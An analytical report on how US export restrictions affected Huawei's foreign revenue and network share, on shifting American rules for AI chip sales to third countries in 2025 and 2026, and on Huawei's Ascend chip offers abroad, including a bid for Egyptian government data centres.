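Huawei's total revenue kept rising until 2020, when it reached 891 billion yuan. It then fell by 29 per cent in 2021, which TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%* attributes to the loss of advanced chips and Google's Android services. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold it because of the restrictions. By 2025 the total had nearly recovered, with a very different geography. The 2018 figures here come from Converge Digest and Pandaily's *Huawei Tops $100 Billion Revenue*, and those for 2025 from Huawei:

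| Revenue, billion yuan | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 372.2 | 616.2 | +66% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 204.5 | 161.4 | −21% |
| Asia Pacific outside China | 81.9 | 50.1 | −39% |
| Americas | 47.9 | 37.2 | −22% |

Revenue from the three foreign regions was about a quarter lower than in 2018, before adjusting for inflation, and their share of the total fell from 46 to 28 per cent. The accounts suggest that any shift the restrictions caused in Huawei's business was towards China.

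Phones probably account for most of the loss abroad. Buyers in Spain or South Africa did not want a phone without Google Maps or the Play store, but buyers in China hardly noticed the change because they had never had Google's services. The 2020 chip rule then damaged the phone business in China too. Huawei later recovered there and was again the country's top seller in 2025, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* (2026). Its consumer division earned 344 billion yuan that year, almost the same as in 2018. Because foreign revenue had fallen so far, most of that recovery must have come from Chinese buyers.

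Network equipment did far better. The market research firm Dell'Oro estimates suppliers' shares of revenue across six types of equipment, including mobile radios, optical transmission and routers. Huawei's worldwide share rose from 28 per cent in 2019 to 31 per cent in 2020, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro: Huawei still top telecom equipment supplier*. This rise says little about third countries, because Chinese operators were building 5G very quickly and both Ericsson and Nokia were gaining ground in mobile radios elsewhere. The shares outside China are more informative:

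| Share of equipment revenue outside China | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | about 20% | about 20% |
| 2022 | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| First half of 2025 | 21% | 17% | 16% |

The first row comes from TelecomTV's *$100 billion telecom equipment market grew 7% in 2021*, which quotes a Dell'Oro analyst as saying that American pressure was affecting Huawei's position outside China. The second comes from TelecomTV's *Huawei is still the world's biggest telecom equipment vendor*. Huawei's share later grew, although the second article said it would probably shrink further as countries such as Germany considered bans. Huawei passed Nokia to become the largest supplier outside China in 2024, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Worldwide Telecom Equipment Down 11 Percent in 2024* (2025). The 2025 figures come from Kizhakedath's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment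 market* (2025). In the first half of 2026, Huawei gained share outside China again, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points, according to IEEE ComSoc. The comparison starts in 2021, so it shows a recovery under the restrictions but not whether Huawei has regained its 2018 position.

Huawei's 21 per cent share of the market outside China understates its position in the countries that allow it to compete, because that market includes North America, where it sells almost nothing. Its share outside North America was 40 per cent in the first half of 2025 and a record 41 per cent for the full year, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Cloud Providers Boost Total Telecom in 2025* (2026), but these figures include China. Outside both, its share can be estimated at roughly 30 per cent, even though those regions include the European countries with bans. Huawei had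 31 per cent of the world market and 40 per cent of the market outside North America, so North America must have made up a little over a fifth of the total. North America and China together made up slightly more than half, which leaves nearly 30 per cent for China. Huawei's 21 per cent of the market outside China therefore equals about 15 per cent of the world market, and it earned this in regions that make up slightly less than half of that market.

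Huawei is stronger in some products than in others. In mobile radios alone, it still ranked third outside China in 2024, behind Ericsson and Nokia, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Global telecom infrastructure market outlook after a dismal 2024*. The research firm Omdia ranked it first for radios in the Middle East and Africa and in Latin America in 2025, but third in Europe, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026).

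Huawei's network business probably survived better than its phone business because it needed far fewer chips. A phone maker sells tens of millions of handsets a year and needs a new, advanced processor for each generation. Base stations sell in much smaller numbers and stay in use for years, so Huawei could keep building them for some time with chips it had stockpiled before the rule took effect. Base stations also don't need Google's apps.

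Huawei's results in cloud computing are harder to interpret. It had 34 cloud regions at the end of 2025, up from 33 in its *Annual Report 2024*. A region is a group of data centres that serves one area, and the total includes those in China. Cloud revenue from customers outside the company fell by 3.5 per cent in 2025, to 32 billion yuan, after growing by 168 per cent in 2020. CSIS reported in 2021 that Huawei had only about 4 per cent of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, much of it in China. Although Huawei has many government customers abroad, it has not become a large cloud company outside China.

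### The replacement products

Being denied American products encouraged Huawei to build, or finish building, its own substitutes. These include the Ascend chips and the Kunpeng processors, which replace Intel's in servers. Huawei's software substitutes include the server operating system openEuler, the database openGauss, and HarmonyOS for phones and other devices. In 2021 Huawei sold its Intel-based server business, for which it could no longer be sure of getting processors.

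Several of these were under way before the listing. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018 and its main Kunpeng processor in January 2019, so it is hard to say, as with Ryad, that denial started the programme. The restrictions gave Huawei a much stronger reason to use its own products, and Chinese customers who feared the same treatment a reason to buy them.

Few of the substitutes went abroad in large numbers. Huawei's replacement for Google's services reached foreign buyers because it came with the phones, but many buyers responded by choosing another brand. At the end of 2025, 36 million devices ran the newer versions of HarmonyOS, which no longer run Android apps directly, and Huawei sold phones with these versions mainly in China. People have downloaded openEuler 5.8 million times worldwide, but a download does not mean that an organization has adopted it, and Huawei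 does not break down the system's 16 million installations by country. A foreign customer of Huawei's cloud may also use Kunpeng servers without having decided to buy any.

Ascend at first spread mostly inside China. In 2021 more than 20 Chinese cities were planning or building AI computing centres on it, while serious offers to foreign buyers came mainly from 2025. AI developers also find it difficult to leave Nvidia's software. Huawei's sales abroad after 2019 were therefore mostly of what it had sold there before: radios, optical equipment, routers, data centres and cloud services. Its replacements for the technology it was denied spread least abroad.

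### Why customers bought, and the security objections

Buyers chose Huawei mostly for ordinary reasons such as price and quality. Hillman and McCalpin found that a country's income predicted safe city purchases about as well as its level of political freedom did, which suggests that buyers cared about price as well as control. Huawei also promised savings, and said that its cloud network in the Brazilian president's offices had cut administrative costs by 20 per cent, though outsiders cannot check this. According to TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*, network executives rate Huawei's technology very highly and usually want it as a supplier where the rules allow, though many won't say so publicly.

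Some governments wanted more control over their data. In 2021 Senegal decided to move government data into a national centre that Huawei had built with money from the Export-Import Bank of China. President Macky Sall said that bringing the data home from foreign servers would strengthen the country's digital sovereignty. Senegal was already relying on foreigners to store its data, though an American official might see the Huawei centre as a new dependence on China. According to Data Centre Magazine (2021), the United States and Europe had long left African countries more or less to fend for themselves.

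There are two kinds of security objection, and the first concerns the Chinese state. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, so Beijing might order Huawei to copy a customer's data or disrupt its network. Chinese hackers reportedly took data and video footage from the African Union's headquarters, where Huawei had supplied equipment. Huawei denied any part in it, and hackers can break into equipment without the maker's help. Ren has said that he would refuse an order to spy on customers. His sincerity is hard to judge and may not matter much, since a Chinese company would find it difficult to defy such an order.

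The other kind concerns careless engineering, and the evidence for it is better. In 2019 the British board that oversaw the inspection of Huawei's equipment reported serious faults in its software, but British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. In 2020 well-known ransomware, already several years old, took down the Cabo Verde government's online services for four days. That suggests neglected updates, for which the government may have been as responsible as Huawei. Huawei generally replies that it puts cyber security above all commercial interests.

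The authorities in Myanmar's capital installed 335 Huawei cameras in a surveillance system that compares faces and number plates with a wanted list. Huawei says that it did not supply the recognition technology. Privacy International responds in *Mapping Huawei's Smart Cities creep* that the recognition software would be useless without the cameras. Both points can be true, and almost any camera maker could offer Huawei's defence.

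These objections have had little effect in poorer countries, judging by the number of deals after 2018. A government that considers Chinese spying unlikely to harm it, or assumes that any foreign supplier could spy, has little reason to pay more for Ericsson's equipment.

### Pushed into poorer countries or already there

People who think denial pushed Huawei towards poorer countries can cite the faster pace of its cloud deals and the company's motives. CSIS argued in 2021 that cloud computing had become integral to Huawei's survival because sanctions had cut off its supply of phone chips. Dell'Oro attributes the recent growth in Huawei's network share partly to its focus on the markets that remained open to it.

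The evidence that Huawei was already established abroad before the restrictions is stronger. It had been signing government cloud deals since 2006, and nearly all of the 73 safe city agreements came before the restrictions could have had much effect. Its customers were the same kinds of countries before and after. Geopolitical Futures' *Even Under Siege, Huawei Increases Its Reach* similarly describes Huawei losing ground in rich countries while it kept expanding in poorer ones, where Chinese finance and diplomacy helped it most.

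Huawei's accounts do not show whether denial drove a large expansion into poorer countries. Germany and Kenya belong to the same reporting region, so a fall in European phone sales could hide a rise in African network sales. But such an expansion would probably have left some sign in Asia Pacific, where revenue in 2025 was still almost two-fifths below its 2018 level. Most likely, denial mainly closed rich markets to Huawei and ruined its foreign phone business, and it also gave the company another reason to work harder where it was already strong.

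Huawei has since gained other reasons to export. In 2025 its revenue grew by 0.2 per cent in China and by about 9 per cent in its three foreign regions. China's three largest operators plan to spend 40 per cent more on computing in 2026 and 24 per cent less on conventional networks. A supplier facing that drop at home would look for customers abroad whether or not it was on the Entity List.

CSIS found that having engineers and contacts at a country's national phone company helped Huawei sell data centres to that country's government. But Huawei's position in networks does not guarantee it sales of other technology, and most customers with a free choice of cloud provider have chosen American firms.

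## American rules for AI chip buyers in third countries, 2025 to 2026

American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, have largely dominated the international market for AI chips, as Adeli notes in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026). A third country that could buy their chips had little reason to consider Huawei's, so its choice depended largely on whether Washington allowed the sale. American policy changed direction twice in under two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration decided to ration chips to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the plan four months later and began promoting exports, but by November 2026 it was again requiring licences for exports to some of the same countries.

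### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based. It also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

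Companies based in 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and Britain, could generally get chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent outsiders enough computing to train an advanced model. The bureau kept its presumption that it would refuse licences for China and the other states under American arms embargoes. All other countries, including Poland and Brazil, could buy limited amounts.

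The bureau set the limits in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models in 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800. Under ordinary licences, each country in the middle group could have chips with a combined score of 790 million installed by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The bureau could double this limit for a government that promised to protect the chips.

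There were several ways to get more. Any customer could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A company from the middle group that passed a security review could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau meant these ceilings to stay about a year behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need. Approved cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could also build in middle-group countries, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their computing in any one of them. A middle-group country could therefore have hosted plenty of American chips, as long as a company approved by Washington ran them.

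The Biden administration wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The bureau wanted a worldwide licence requirement so that officials could see where chips went, citing credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. It also wanted the largest clusters to stay in places where theft was less likely, and it expected the caps to push companies in the middle group into accepting American security rules in return for more chips.

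Critics objected that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to China. According to Peddie's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had Huawei in mind when he said, "If we stop participating in a market, someone else will step in." The rule also risked offending friendly governments. TrendForce (2025) reports that it imposed chip controls on India, Malaysia and Poland for the first time and capped sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which already needed American approval.

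However, the rule capped chip exports to these countries rather than banning them. Most of the middle group probably had no plans to buy 50,000 H100s by 2027, so they had more reason to feel slighted than to fear a shortage. The objection was stronger for the few countries with very large plans, such as the Gulf states.

### The withdrawal of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department argued that the rule could damage relations with key partners by treating them as second-tier.

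There was little evidence at the time that buyers were turning to China. A week after the withdrawal, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, justified the decision by citing a Malaysian official's announcement of a project using Ascend chips. *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that the official's office then retracted her remarks and that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The argument for dropping the rule relied on a forecast that its caps would send customers to Huawei, which nobody can confirm because the rule never took effect.

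### The warning about Ascend chips

On the day the bureau dropped the rule, the Commerce Department also said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The department soon replaced this statement with a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models, according to The Japan Times.

The new wording treated a violation as highly probable rather than certain, as the first statement had, but the legal threat remained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) told companies in the United States and abroad that using these chips without the bureau's authorisation could lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges. A user could in principle escape liability by showing that Huawei and its manufacturer had the necessary American licences,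 but the two companies are very unlikely to have had them.

General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item covered by US export rules if they know that somebody has broken those rules in connection with it. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this has happened. The bureau reasoned that the foreign direct product rule probably covers Ascend chips, so making them without an American licence would have broken export controls. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes that the bureau made it hard for any user to plead ignorance by publishing this reasoning. He notes that the bureau had used the same method in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of the rules.

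The guidance covers any Chinese chip above a set performance level. It lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, and would presumably also cover the newer 950 series. It exempts companies that obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

Bureau officials told industry groups that the prohibition would apply not only to the user of an Ascend chip but also to a company that supplied a part for a server containing one, or updated software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear, because such a company is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself.

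For most foreign users, losing export privileges is probably a more realistic danger than prison. A phone company that could no longer buy American servers or software would be in serious trouble, but a ministry that buys little from the United States has less to lose. Complying may also carry a risk, because on 21 May China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for any organisation or individual that helped implement the American measures. A company with business in both countries could therefore be penalised by either.

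The warning makes Ascend less attractive abroad, but it may also add to the worries about American pressure that lead some governments to look for another supplier.

### Promoting the American stack

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gives reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI as one of its goals. A group of companies has to offer a package containing:

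- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

The companies must also name the countries they want to sell to and explain who would build, own and run the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Chinese state banks had offered Huawei's customers credit for two decades, and the order brought American sellers closer to having similar support. The packages must still comply with export controls, although selected groups get faster licence reviews, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The programme excludes Chinese companies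 and technology.

The programme started slowly. The department invited proposals for standing packages from April to June 2026 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose 33, including one involving the software company Salesforce, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). From 30 November, companies could apply to form a group for a specific foreign deal, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires, as the programme's website explains. This could suit a country that wants American chips but not an American model.

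The programme does not appear to have completed any sales by late November 2026. The large deals came from direct talks between governments. In November, the United States agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement does not cover deliveries.

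Even a long list of sales would not show that the programme had worked. If Nvidia would have sold the same chips to the same customer without it, the programme did not keep that customer from Huawei. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as an instrument of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway.

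### The Gulf authorisations

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. According to the Middle East Institute, the approval let "both companies" buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. This could mean 35,000 between them or 35,000 each, but the institute also refers to an initial sale of 35,000 chips, which suggests a combined limit.

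Either number is small compared with what the two countries hope to build. The institute estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 chips would fill about 7 per cent of it and 70,000 about 14 per cent.

G42 might have been able to buy a similar number of chips under the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned for being too strict, if it had passed the rule's security review. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the H100's processing performance, so the 35,000 approved chips would have exceeded the rule's basic cap for a whole country up to 2027. But a company that had passed the review could have installed the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025.

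The security conditions are harder to compare because the department did not publish them. It required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Diffusion Rule's conditions were public, so a company in Kenya or India could have read what it needed to do. The Middle East Institute, which supports the Gulf sales, wants the department to publish the new conditions for the same reason. Unless it does, outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement keeps chips or computing from reaching China.

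In July 2026 the United States reportedly moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gives it the same preferential status as close American allies. Adeli writes that this cleared Nvidia and AMD chips for G42 and its cloud business, Core42, without individual approvals. If so, the UAE went from having a cap to being treated much like Japan in eighteen months. Adeli describes American policy in 2026 as negotiated inclusion, in which countries bargain for access one by one. This favours countries with money to spend, such as Saudi Arabia, which had announced it would spend up to $60 billion on American AI technology. A poorer country has less to bargain with, although it may be able to use an offer from Huawei to get Washington's attention.

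### Chinese companies using chips abroad

Dropping the Diffusion Rule also seems to have made it easier for Chinese companies to get American chips. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. It became less clear which licensing requirements still applied after the bureau stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had set new ones for the whole world. As a result, Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Blackwell chips without licences, according to Quartz (2026).

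On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese subsidiaries had very likely bought chips at scale, according to investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026), but the number they bought is unknown.

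Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad owned by others. The bureau restricted this with the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule followed the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the bureau.

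Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre serves Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary counts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers all the data centres that a host runs as a linked system, so the host cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them.

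A host must therefore find out who owns its customers, directly and indirectly, and track how much computing it provides to Chinese ones. If it goes over the limit after the chips arrive, it needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Hosts that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide each application on its merits. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which it did not consider the same kind of security threat.

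The United States cannot easily inspect a foreign data centre or switch off its chips, so the rule depends on hosts wanting to buy more American chips. Washington therefore has considerable power over a host that plans to expand, but less over one that already has enough chips. The rule may also lead Chinese companies to seek computing abroad that does not use American chips. A host could meet that demand with Huawei's Ascend chips, although the 2025 guidance would put it at legal risk. If Huawei had chips to spare, the rule could help to spread Chinese chips.

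The bureau formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time, but it did not go back to treating all third countries alike:

| Buyer in | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | After the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Germany | Generally no licence | No licence |
| India, Poland | Licence and national cap | No licence |
| Malaysia, Brazil | Licence and national cap | Licence, but no cap; American-owned companies exempt |
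| Saudi Arabia | Licence and national cap | Licence, but no cap |
| UAE | Licence and national cap | Reportedly the same status as close allies |

The limits on serving Chinese customers now apply in all of these countries. A Malaysian company that planned a data centre in late 2024 has since faced a cap, the withdrawal of that cap, and then a licence requirement. This unpredictability may have done more than any single rule to make buyers want a second supplier.

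### Whether to sell or withhold

Supporters of selling American chips abroad argue that a country that builds its AI on them will keep buying American technology, because its engineers learn Nvidia's software and its later data centres have to work with earlier ones. The Middle East Institute expects the Gulf sales to keep the region tied to American technology and to let American companies serve Asia and Africa from there. It also argues that clear terms would encourage other countries to choose American systems over Chinese ones.

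The Gulf states are willing to spend heavily on American chips when they can get them, which supports this view. So does the history of armed drones. Several American partners bought drones from China after the United States refused to sell to them, and the United States did not quickly win back the market when it later relaxed its rules. But Chinese AI chips, unlike Chinese drones, were not available in quantity. Nvidia's own warnings also deserve some caution, since the company expected to lose $5.5 billion in a single quarter from tighter controls on the H20, its chip for China.

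Those who would withhold chips argue that sales to third countries give China computing power it could not otherwise get. McGuire's assessment of the subsidiaries' purchases and the suspicions about Megaspeed support their case. The Information has linked more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China to Huang's ties with the former Megaspeed executive. The November rule restricting remote access, which The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* anticipated, suggests that the Trump administration came to take the problem seriously. But nobody has a reliable total, so it is hard to say whether the leaks provide a small or large part of China's computing power.

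They also argue that Huawei had too few chips to replace Nvidia abroad. In May 2025, Peddie reported that Huawei was barely meeting demand inside China. More than a year later, Huawei was bidding to supply government data centres in Egypt, and a win would still have been the first known export of its most advanced Ascend chips. A country that hit the Diffusion Rule's cap in 2025 would probably have waited, rented from an American cloud or bought fewer chips. Huawei's shortage is the best evidence against the forecast that led to the rule's withdrawal. But that evidence holds only while the shortage lasts, and a policy meant to last for years has to allow for the possibility that Huawei's supply will grow.

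Supporters and opponents of chip sales often count the same sale differently. If a data centre in South-East Asia buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese company that is training a model, supporters can point to a host country using American hardware, while opponents can point to a Chinese model that the hardware made possible and that people in other third countries may adopt. The remote access rule is meant to allow the sale but stop the Chinese company from using the chips. Its success will depend on how honestly hosts report their customers and how many hosts can do without Chinese business.

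## Huawei's offers of AI chips and computing abroad, 2025 to 2026

In the year and a half after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei offered its Ascend chips to buyers in the Gulf, South-East Asia and Egypt. It does not appear to have completed a sale to any of them by early December 2026, but it had begun renting Ascend computing to foreign customers, at least some of it from a data centre in China.

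None of Huawei's known attempts to place Ascend chips abroad seems to have got as far as a signed contract:

| Date | Customer or place | Computing on offer | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend "units" | Announced, then retracted |
| July 2025 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | A few thousand 910B chips | Offered |
| June 2026 | Latin America | 950-series chips in Huawei's own cloud | Under study by Huawei |
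| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips, mostly 950 series | Bid submitted |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | Unknown number of 910C chips | Under review by the government |
| November 2026 | Foreign customers of a cluster in Shantou, China | 950DT chips, by remote access | Working |
| November 2026 | Overseas customers of Huawei Cloud | 950-series chips, by remote access | On sale |

### Malaysia's announcement

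On 19 May 2025 Malaysia launched a national AI programme. Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that the country would deploy 3,000 "units" of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 and that DeepSeek would make a model available, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*. A day later, her office retracted the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason.

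A unit could have meant a chip or a server, which usually holds several chips. A Bloomberg article of July 2025, republished by Advisor Perspectives, put the number at about 3,000 chips and said the project was private and the Malaysian government had distanced itself from it.

American pressure probably contributed to the retraction, which came a week after the Commerce Department warned companies about using Ascend chips. Malaysia had a lot to lose, because Oracle and other American firms were planning very large data centres there and wanted to fill them with Nvidia chips. The project may also have been less advanced than the speech suggested.

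The episode is weak evidence that denial drives buyers to Huawei. Malaysia faced a cap under the Diffusion Rule while it prepared the programme, since Washington withdrew the rule only six days before the launch. However, 3,000 chips would have fitted easily under the cap of about 50,000 H100s. The project's planners must have had another reason to want Huawei's chips, such as price or wanting a second supplier.

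### Offers in the Gulf and Thailand

Bloomberg reported that by July 2025 Huawei had approached possible customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering each of them 910B chips in the low thousands. Huawei offered this older model because it had too few of the better 910C and was keeping those for Chinese firms that could not buy the best American chips.

The offers had little appeal for buyers with access to Nvidia chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had just struck deals for well over a million American chips over several years, although Washington had not yet approved the shipments. People in the UAE, including at its AI university, showed no interest in Huawei's offers. The status of the talks in Thailand was unclear. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority seemed the most likely buyer, and one person described its talks with Huawei as advanced. But a Saudi state-backed AI fund had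 also said that it would divest from China if the United States asked.

American officials drew opposite conclusions from these offers. Some wanted to approve the Gulf sales quickly, before Huawei could win customers with a small order and later supply them with larger ones. Others thought Washington had time to negotiate strict security conditions, because Huawei had only a few thousand second-best chips to offer. No Huawei sale followed in the next year, which fits the second view. But the United States authorised chips for both Gulf countries in November 2025, so nobody can know whether Saudi Arabia would have bought from Huawei if it had had to wait longer.

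### Three ways to supply computing

Huawei can sell chips to a foreign buyer, which installs them in its own data centre. This gives the buyer the most control. If Huawei later stops supplying the country, the machines keep running for a while, though without new parts or software updates. The buyer also takes on the legal risk that the American guidance of 2025 created.

Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, says in Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* that keeping the machines in Egypt does not guarantee control of them. A government also needs to control the software, the encryption keys and the updates.

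Huawei can instead rent out chips installed in data centres that it runs abroad. It already has the data centres for this, including its Cairo cloud region, which covers 28 African countries according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *Huawei first hyperscaler to launch public cloud in Egypt*. The customer avoids a large purchase and doesn't need engineers who can maintain Ascend machines, but Huawei keeps the hardware and can stop the service.

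In June 2026, Mark Chen, who heads Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said the company was studying whether to run its newest Ascend chips inside its own services in the region (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). He gave no timeline. The 950 series had gone on sale in China only in March, and Chen said its deployment there was still in the early stages.

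In the third method, the chips stay in China and foreign customers use them over the internet. In 2025 Huawei was already offering Gulf and Asian customers remote access to its CloudMatrix 384, a system built from the 910C chips that it would not export. This method is the easiest for a supplier short of chips, because Chinese customers can use the same machines when foreign customers are not using them.

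Remote access is also the hardest method for the United States to obstruct, since no chip crosses a border. The American warning about *using* Ascend chips might cover someone who rents one, but officials would have trouble identifying the customers. The main drawback for customers is that their data goes to China. A company that wants cheap translations may not mind, but a government that wants to keep its population register in the country will. A police force with thousands of cameras will mind too, and it would also have to send large amounts of video over a long distance.

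### Egypt's tender

Huawei's most detailed known offer of Ascend chips abroad was to Egypt, where the company was already well established. It opened its Cairo cloud region in 2024 and announced plans to invest $300 million in the country over five years. In September 2024, China and Egypt announced five technology agreements, including work on an Arabic language model and research on chip design.

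In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. According to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026), Huawei offered 1,408 of its top 950-series chips for a cloud to train AI models. It offered another 600 chips, either 950-series or older 910Bs, for two clusters to run trained models. Huawei proposed to finish the work in 12 months. It may have included the 910B option because it was unsure of having enough new chips, or to lower the price.

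The data centres would serve the military, surveillance and other public services, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips*. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company that has also been on the Entity List since 2019. Their proposal included technology to recognise people and vehicles, linked to a national population database, and a wider "situation awareness" system. Some of the video examples in the 102-page presentation carried the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026).

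Huawei's offer to Egypt resembles the "safe city" systems it had been selling for years, but with much more computing power. The insignia suggest that the system was close to what Chinese police use. If so, Huawei was using an established line of business to find a first foreign customer for Ascend.

Almost everything known about the bid comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and unnamed people. The many other articles about it mostly repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they are not independent confirmation. Huawei declined to comment. The details are specific enough to make the bid believable, but the bid shows only what Huawei proposed, and Egypt may not have wanted every part of it.

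It is also unclear how far denial had pushed Egypt towards Huawei. American AI chips have needed Washington's approval to enter Egypt since 2023, so Egypt itself faced a mild form of denial. But there is no public sign that the United States had refused chips for this project. American officials and companies had concentrated on Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Egypt may have received less attention than it wanted. Mohamed Azzam, a technology management specialist, told Alhurra that Huawei's chips cost less and might be easier to get, while Nvidia's had more computing power and better software. A buyer could prefer Huawei for those reasons even if no one had refused to sell it American chips.

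### The American response and Xi's visit

After learning of the bid, the State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a group to make a rival offer. By 27 August, none of the three had confirmed that it would take part. The department said Egypt was one of dozens of countries it was talking to about American AI. It could also have used its control over chip licences to pressure Cairo, but Bloomberg could not establish whether officials had raised the subject.

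Chinese president Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September. During his visit, China and Egypt signed 25 agreements on trade, technology, military ties and other subjects (Hamzawy, *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit*, 2026). Their joint statement mentioned data centres and semiconductors, which *U.S.-China Showdown Over Egypt Data Center* (Financial News, 2026) said could help Huawei's bid. But on AI, the two presidents agreed only to "expand cooperation" and signed nothing concrete, according to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula.

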